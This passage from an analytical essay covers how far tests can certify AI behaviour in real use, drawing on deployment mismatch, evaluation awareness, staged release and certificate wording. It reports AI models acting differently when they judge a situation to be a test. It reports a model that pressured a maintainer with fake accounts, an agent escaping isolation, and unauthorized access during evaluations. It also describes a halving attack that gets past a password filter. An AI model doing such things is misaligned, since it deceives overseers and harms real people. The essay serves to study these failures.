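(Srivastava also extends this bound to unsafe systems whose outputs differ only partly when the condition holds. The extension contains a factor of 1 − c, where c measures how much the outputs differ. It therefore gives zero for c = 1, although the original theorem covers exactly that case and gives a positive bound. Nobody should rely on the extension until someone corrects it.)

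In Srivastava's cryptographic result, the condition holds on every input in real use, yet no efficient tester can find it without information that the users' side has. The paper concludes that a δ much larger than ε is a computational phenomenon. But the same gap can arise without cryptography when customers know something the tester doesn't. If they begin every conversation with a secret 100-bit string, like the one that triggers the neuron described earlier, then δ = 1, but the tester has almost no chance of finding the string.

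### What inspecting the internals adds

Srivastava's last theorem is meant to show a way around the barrier. In it, the tester has a *probe*, a program that reads the system's internal values and guesses whether the condition is present. If the probe is right with probability α₀ when the condition is absent and α₁ when it is present, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. A probe that guesses at random, with even odds, has γ = 0, and one that is right 90 percent of the time in both cases has γ = 0.8.

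According to the theorem, estimating the average loss in use to within ε_R, with a probability of error of at most η, takes

18/(γ²ε_R²) · ln(12/η)

samples from real use, and as many from the test distribution. For γ = 0.8 and ε_R = η = 0.05, that is about 61,700 of each. If the tester can see the losses on the real samples, a much simpler method is to average them. A standard inequality (Hoeffding's) shows that ln(2/η)/(2ε_R²), or about 740 samples, are enough for the same accuracy, without a probe.

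So the theorem is useful only if the tester can see real inputs but not how badly the system did on them. Srivastava takes the losses from the test samples, but these can't show how the system behaves when the condition holds if no test input meets it. If the condition holds on one test input in a million, there is only about a 6 percent chance that any of 61,700 test inputs will meet it.

The method also gives wrong answers when the losses come from real use. Suppose the condition holds on 10 percent of real inputs, the system always fails on those and never on others, and α₀ = α₁ = 0.9. The true failure rate is then 10 percent. The probe flags 18 percent of inputs, and the system fails on half of the flagged ones and about 1.2 percent of the rest. Srivastava's formulas give an estimate of 1.2 percent from these figures, and more data would not improve it.

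The mistake is in the proof that the loss estimates are right on average. The proof multiplies each group's average loss by the group's size, but the formulas don't include this factor. If we add this factor to the formulas, everything that depends on the probe cancels, and the estimate is just the average loss over all the samples.

Whether the losses are visible depends on the failure. A program can search recorded conversations for a leaked password. Judging medical advice takes an expert, but a company could pay one to read 740 answers. A probe is more helpful when nobody can grade the real answers, because it can still estimate how often the condition occurs. If the probe above flags 18 percent of real inputs, the condition holds on (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8 = 10 percent of them, and about 1,150 ungraded inputs are enough to estimate this share to within 5 percentage points. The tester can then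 create the condition deliberately and measure the failure rate under it. But the estimate requires α₀ and α₁, and measuring them takes known examples of the condition, so this method doesn't work for a condition that nobody has discovered.

### How similar is similar enough

Srivastava also gives a rule for testers whose inputs only approximate real use. Let τ be the largest difference between the probability of any set of inputs in testing and its probability in use. The failure rate in use is at most τ higher than in testing. With τ = 0.01, testers who certify a rate of 0.1 percent can claim a rate of at most 1.1 percent in use. In the example with 10,000 tests, τ is at least about 0.1, so the tests can't rule out a failure rate of 10 percent in use.

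If no input is more than r times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in testing. This bound is sometimes more informative than τ, because a tester who oversamples unusual requests can keep r small even when τ is large.

Neither number is easy to establish for a language model. Long prompts rarely repeat, so two samples may have almost no prompts in common, whether they come from the same traffic or from quite different traffic. A tester can compare prompts by language, length or topic, but the system's behavior may depend on a feature the tester didn't compare.

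### A release that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of tests that failed to predict what users would encounter. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its assistant ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

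Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally gave good results. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and it went ahead because the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. The problem was clear two days after the release was complete. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

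Unrepresentative inputs were only part of the problem. The evaluations on fixed prompts were too narrow, but the A/B tests used real people with real requests. Those tests measured success by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and people often approve of an answer that agrees with them. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's training signals, so the A/B tests rewarded some of the same behavior that training had. A larger trial would probably have looked just as good, because adding more users doesn't fix a measure that fails to detect the problem.

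OpenAI also writes that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier. Tests that matched earlier use would have given these conversations too little weight.

### Models that take a situation for a test

Srivastava's condition could also be "the input does not look like a test". Then ε is the share of test inputs that the model wrongly classifies as real use, and δ is the share of real inputs that it correctly classifies as real.

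*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of 37 open-weight models could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, meaning that it would correctly rank a random pair of one test and one ordinary input about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Framing a request as hypothetical lowered the rate of outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. On a benchmark of harmful requests, 21 of the 140 framing effects measured were statistically significant, with compliance rising by as much as 30 points. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results at the usual 5 percent threshold, so the effect looks real but far from universal.

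Tests can catch a model that sometimes mistakes them for real use. If it mistook one test in ten and misbehaved each time, it would have only a 0.5 percent chance of getting through 50 tests unnoticed. But a score of 0.714 doesn't show that a model makes such mistakes, because the score is an average over all inputs. Suppose a model recognizes one real input in ten with certainty, from a cue that never appears in tests, and can't tell the rest from tests. It scores only 0.55, but ε = 0 and δ = 0.1, so no number of tests from that distribution would reveal what it does after seeing the cue. Nayan and colleagues also conclude that no single awareness score is a reliable guide to safety in use, because the ability to detect a test and the change in behavior vary independently.

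The kind of test a model believes it is taking also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) looks at models' written reasoning and links the belief that a test is about capabilities to greater compliance. Suppressing all mention of tests would therefore lump together cases that affect behavior differently.

Models can also mistake real events for part of a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people during its cybersecurity evaluations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

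In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the evaluation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so its reasoning doesn't show that it would have behaved well if it had known they were real. The incident is therefore not a clear case of a model behaving one way in tests and another way in reality. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

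Good behavior in a test is hard to interpret if the model may have recognized the test. AISI tested whether two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research, and saw no spontaneous attempts. But it can't rule out that the models behaved differently because they were aware of being evaluated. Choosing test inputs at random doesn't remove this doubt if every input contains the same sign that it is a test.

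### Sampling from real traffic

The most direct remedy is to draw the test inputs from real use. If the condition holds on 10 percent of real inputs, a random sample of 29 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one where it holds. If the condition holds on a test input with probability only ε = 10⁻⁶, reaching the same chance takes about three million test inputs.

Before a new version has any users, the company can test it on requests recorded from the current version. This works well for single requests. In a longer conversation, the user's second message responds to the old version's first answer, and may make no sense after a different answer. Tests that use recorded driving have the same problem, because a new controller that brakes earlier would soon put the car in a position that isn't in the recording. People may also use the new version for different things, especially if it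 can do more.

An average over all traffic can hide a high failure rate for a small group. Even if 3,000 tests without a failure support an overall failure rate of at most 0.1 percent, a group that sends 1 percent of the requests could still have a failure rate of 10 percent. For example, a carmaker would need about 3,000 failure-free trips in snow to support the same 0.1 percent bound for drivers in a snowy region.

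### Releasing in stages

A company can also release the system to a small share of its users, check the results, and then release it to more. This tests the actual system on current requests, including the later turns of conversations. On a service with a billion requests a day, a release to 1 percent of users produces ten million requests on the first day. If a reliable grader checks them all and finds no failure, the failure rate is at most about 3 in ten million, which could still mean 300 failures a day across the full service.

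Random selection of early users matters because volunteers may use the system differently from other users. After the sycophancy update, OpenAI said it might introduce an optional "alpha" phase for people who want to give direct feedback. These volunteers can describe problems that ratings miss, but they are not a random sample of users.

Staged release also exposes real people to the failures it is meant to find, so it suits failures that the company can notice early and reverse. Some failures appear only after long use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes Anthropic's 24-hour review before it let the model act more widely as an agent inside the company. The most concerning behaviors appeared only after that review, in monitored internal use, partly because long-running tasks across networks are hard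 to test in a short time.

### Renewing the certificate from use

Even a perfect sample of this month's traffic may not represent next month's. Jones and colleagues point out that data from a beta test can partly correct a mismatch between testing and deployment, but not a change over time. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends continuous monitoring and "recurrent authorization", so that permission to operate depends on repeated review.

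A certifier could grade a fresh random sample of conversations each week, which is a good way to catch large changes. If a new condition affects 10 percent of traffic and always causes a failure, a sample of 30 conversations has a 96 percent chance of including at least one such failure. Confirming every week that the failure rate is still below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure, and somewhat more if the certifier limits the total risk of error over many renewals. User complaints can't replace the random sample, because people report some failures far more readily than others, and satisfied users of a sycophantic assistant may not report any.

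A changed system needs new evidence even if its users stay the same. By the time of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it concluded from the episode that no launch is small. Test results from before an update can support certification of the updated system only if the certifier has some reason to think that the update didn't affect the property being certified.

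Monitoring also depends on finding the failures in the records. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three cases of unauthorized access to real systems. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while assembling material for an outside evaluator, and identified a fourth incident among them, from January.

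## Wording a certificate and judging someone else's

People who rely on a certificate usually did not see the tests or the proof behind it. The certifier therefore has to write down at least six things:

1. the property, with the rule for deciding whether an output breaks it, and the version and settings of the system;
2. the inputs covered, either as a set or as a distribution that someone could sample from;
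3. the access the certifier had, such as answers only or the weights as well;
4. the assumptions, with the evidence for each;
5. the risk that the procedure certifies a system without the property;
6. what the certificate does not cover.

Agarwal's list is shorter. She asks which of soundness, completeness and tractability the verifier gives up, what the remaining guarantee covers, and what it leaves out. Of those three properties, only soundness affects how far a reader can trust a certificate. Completeness matters to a developer whose system the certifier rejected, and tractability matters to whoever paid for the verification.

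For the guarantee itself, she asks for one number, ε, which in her account of random testing is the risk of certifying a misaligned system. Random tests also need a bound on the failure rate, because "95 percent confidence" is meaningless without a claim such as "at most one failure in 1,000". She also doesn't ask what access the tester had or what the tester assumed. A tester can prove from two answers that a program is increasing everywhere, but only by already knowing that it is either increasing or decreasing, and a reader who doesn't know about that assumption can't judge the proof.

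Agarwal analyzed four claims published in 2022 and 2023. One was OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. She accepted it as accurate for OpenAI's internal test prompts but noted that it doesn't limit the failure rate on other prompts. It doesn't give a failure rate for the test prompts either. An 82 percent reduction could be from 50 percent to 9 percent, or from one in 1,000 to about one in 5,600.

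Her labels are less reliable than her comments. She says a claim about Gemini Ultra's top scores on safety benchmarks lacks completeness, because the benchmarks leave other behavior uncertified. But a verifier that relied on those scores could certify a system that misbehaves elsewhere, which is a failure of soundness.

### One claim rewritten three ways

The claim "This assistant never reveals the stored password" covers only the first of the six items, and only vaguely. It is also false for many assistants. A language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, and the assistant samples the next token from those probabilities. Unless its settings exclude unlikely tokens, any answer has some chance of containing the password. A certifier can defend three narrower claims.

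The first is a proof from the weights on a bounded set of inputs:

*"Version 4.1, always choosing the most likely token and stopping after 200 tokens, never outputs the password on any prompt made by filling the ten blanks in the attached template. We proved this from the weights."*

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the template gives 10⁵⁰ prompts, far too many to run. Nobody can yet prove how a large assistant behaves on all of them without running them. For now, the certifier would probably have to choose a set of prompts small enough to run in full.

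If even one prompt from the template yields the password, this claim is false, and the verifier made a mistake or the company deployed something other than what the verifier checked. A leak on a prompt outside the template does not contradict the claim.

The certifier can instead state a failure rate:

*"We drew 3,000 requests at random, independently, from those that users without the password sent in November 2026. The assistant, at its default settings, did not reveal the password in response to any of them. At 95 percent confidence, its failure rate on such requests is at most 0.1 percent."*

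One leak does not refute this claim, because a rate of 0.1 percent allows about ten leaks in 10,000 requests. A fresh sample of 3,000 requests could refute it by producing eight or more leaks, which would happen only about 1 percent of the time at a failure rate of 0.1 percent. A critic can also undermine the claim without finding any leak, by showing that the company ran the test several times and reported only the clean run.

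The remaining option is a universal claim that depends on how the company built the system. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe a suitable design. A program called a *judge* receives each input together with the model's output. If the judge approves the output, the user sees it. Otherwise the user sees a fixed reply that the judge is sure to approve. As long as the model and the judge both finish running, the user sees only approved outputs, whatever the model does. The certifier can then write:

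*"Whatever users type, no reply they see contains the password unless they have already supplied it, provided that every reply passes through the attached filter and the filter runs as written."*

The certifier can support this claim by reading the filter's code and checking how the company connected it, without knowing anything about the model's weights. The claim would be false if the password appeared in a filtered reply. If an agent bypassed the filter by emailing the password to someone, the conditional claim would still be true even though the password had leaked, so the evidence for the condition deserves the closest reading.

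| | Proof on a bounded set | Failure rate | Conditional universal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | 10⁵⁰ versions of one template | Unauthorized requests as sent in November | All |
| Access | Weights | Answers and request logs | Filter code and connections |
| Main assumptions | The verifier is correct and the company runs these weights | The draws are independent and the grader catches leaks | Every reply passes through the filter |
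| Risk of error | None if the assumptions hold | 5 percent | None if the assumptions hold |
| Not covered | Every other prompt | Attackers who search for a request that works | Hints, encodings and other channels |

The filter can block every reply that contains the password and still let a user work it out. Suppose the password is a four-digit PIN, and a user asks the assistant to list the first five thousand possible PINs. If the filter blocks the list, the PIN is on it; otherwise, the PIN is in the other half. The user can keep halving the range this way and find the PIN in at most 14 requests. A long random password has too many possibilities for this attack, but the assistant could still give out half of it in one reply and half in the next. Melo and colleagues warn that a guarantee about single outputs may not hold when a program runs the model in a loop, as agents do.

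### Three claims from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, covers the company's safeguards from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The stop happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions. The models also stop if the control system fails.

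The claim that output stops within 35 seconds of an order is universal and rests on the system's design. It is easy to test, because one log showing output 36 seconds after an order would refute it. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or program gives the order. On September 20, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects internet access, so the total delay depends mostly on how quickly that detection happens.

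日本時事新聞 also reports that OpenAI monitors all use of frontier models in research, a claim that one unmonitored run would refute. A reader would also need to know what share of misbehavior the monitors catch to interpret a month without alarms. OpenAI does not claim that the models are safe at this stage. It relies on isolation and monitoring because it believes alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm.

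In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it believes its model Astra meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testing can establish this claim, because every successful break-in is direct evidence of the ability, whatever the model does on other inputs. The opposite claim, that a model is below the threshold, covers every prompt, tool and strategy that anyone might try. Failed attempts can't prove it, so a developer who reports that a model is not dangerous needs much stronger evidence.

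In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI promises not to deploy models with High capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. An outsider could show that OpenAI had skipped this procedure. But no test result can show that the risks are not sufficiently minimized, because the phrase sets no limit for a result to exceed. The promise is about how OpenAI makes decisions, and to turn it into a certificate, OpenAI would have to name a property and a limit, such as a maximum share of attacks from a stated distribution that get past the safeguards.

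OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, defines safety cases as comprehensive, structured arguments about risk, based on evidence. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

### From "no general procedure" to one particular system

Some writers think the barrier implies much more than that certifiers should word their claims carefully. Many of their conclusions rely on inferring something about particular systems from the claim that no procedure works for every system.

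Melo and colleagues sketch a proof that any verifier that always reaches a verdict is wrong about some program. For any such verifier, they construct a program that contains the verifier's code and runs it on the program itself. The program then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves if the verdict is "misaligned".

But the proof constructs a different troublesome program for each verifier, not a single program that defeats all of them. If a sound verifier may decline to certify, it declines and the program then behaves well, so the only consequence is that one aligned program has no certificate.

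Agarwal concludes that people should treat alignment verification as "structured risk management", not as progress toward a certificate that, according to her results, cannot exist. Her best argument is that neither faster hardware nor better training removes the barriers, and she is right that developers should therefore say which guarantee they gave up. But her theorems concern verifiers for a whole class of models, and a certificate for one system can exist, as it does for the neuron whose weights are all zero.

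She also argues that any property that finite observations can certify amounts to passing a test, and that the system may do anything on other inputs. The program known to be either increasing or decreasing is a counterexample, because its outputs on two inputs show which it is everywhere.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) concludes that no system can be both "AI" and "safety-critical". It argues that safety-critical engineering depends on listing every way a system can fail, while people use machine learning because they can't write such a list. This is somewhat persuasive for a rule like "avoid harm", which nobody knows how to spell out in full. The argument fails for narrower rules, because a proof can rule out failures that nobody listed, as the proofs about aircraft collision-warning networks do.

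Yao also argues that safe systems have zero volume among all possible systems. This would not rule out building a safe one, because developers don't choose systems at random. Similarly, a person can deliberately pick 5 even though a number drawn at random between 0 and 10 has zero probability of being exactly 5.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that general systems, especially those that rewrite themselves, are inherently unverifiable. He proves that for certain update rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether an update will preserve its safety status. He infers that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe. That inference is wrong, but the theorem is a good reason to check a new version before carrying over an old certificate.

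Suppose a dose controller is safe if it gives a dose at every reading and never more than 10 milligrams. Each night it rewrites itself by this rule:

- If its dose at reading 0 is at least 5, it moves every dose halfway toward 5.
- If its dose at reading 0 is below 5, it sets every dose to 20.

A controller that gives 4 milligrams everywhere is safe today and dangerous tomorrow, so the rule can make a safe controller unsafe, as the theorem requires. (The theorem also requires that a program that never gives an output be unsafe and stay unsafe, which is true here.) But a controller that starts at 6 milligrams everywhere gives 5.5 the next day, then 5.25, then 5.125. Its dose never stops changing but always stays within 5 to 6 milligrams, because the number halfway between 5 and any dose in that range is also in that range. This one-line proof settles whether the controller stays safe, although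 no algorithm can settle that question for every possible controller.

Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar argument about supervision. A supervisor that checks only some of a system's behavior can miss a violation, while one powerful enough to check everything is too general to certify. Adding another supervisor doesn't help, because the new one has the same problem. This is a serious objection to using one general AI to certify another. It doesn't apply to the password filter, which is much simpler than the assistant but checks every reply before the user sees it.

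### Building from parts already proved safe

Melo and colleagues draw the most hopeful conclusion, which is that if developers start with parts that have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, everything they build has the property too. Developers can build infinitely many systems this way without anyone having to certify an arbitrary one.

Melo and colleagues' main example is halting. A network layer always finishes its calculation, and so does any finite stack of layers. Halting doesn't make a system aligned, as they acknowledge, but it makes alignment decidable in principle if the inputs have a fixed size. This may not help in practice. They suggest limiting systems to a "tractable" time such as 2⁸⁰ steps, but a computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to finish.

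Gumbau Mezquita objects that a certificate for one finite system doesn't carry over to others. This objection is weaker when a developer keeps the same output filter through every update, because the developer then needs only a proof about the filter.

The harder problem is finding combinations that preserve the property. For example, two pumps that each give at most 10 milligrams can together give a patient 20. A judge must also be able to recognize a violation, which is easy when the violation is an exact password. For harmful content in general, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a proof by Ball and colleagues that, for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that filtering outputs can be intractable too.

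### Safety as continuing work

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Großmann concludes that AI safety is an ongoing challenge that nobody can settle by verifying a property of a model. Much of the argument would hold even if verification were easy. People disagree about what they want from AI, their wishes change, and using AI can change them. Systems that each follow their rules can also cause harm together, as the two pumps do.

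Großmann's discussion of hindsight also supports specifying the property before testing. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer in 2000, as its users wished, and transformers later caused great harm. Anyone judging the system by the outcome could then call it misaligned, although nobody could have known this in 2000. If people decide what a system was supposed to do only after seeing the results, no certificate can be right or wrong when the certifier signs it.

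Not every certificate goes out of date quickly. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions. A limiter that keeps a dose at or below 10 milligrams will keep doing so however public opinion changes, as long as the device works and nobody alters it. If doctors later decide that the safe limit is 8 milligrams, the old certificate will still be true, but the hospital will need a new limiter and a new certificate.
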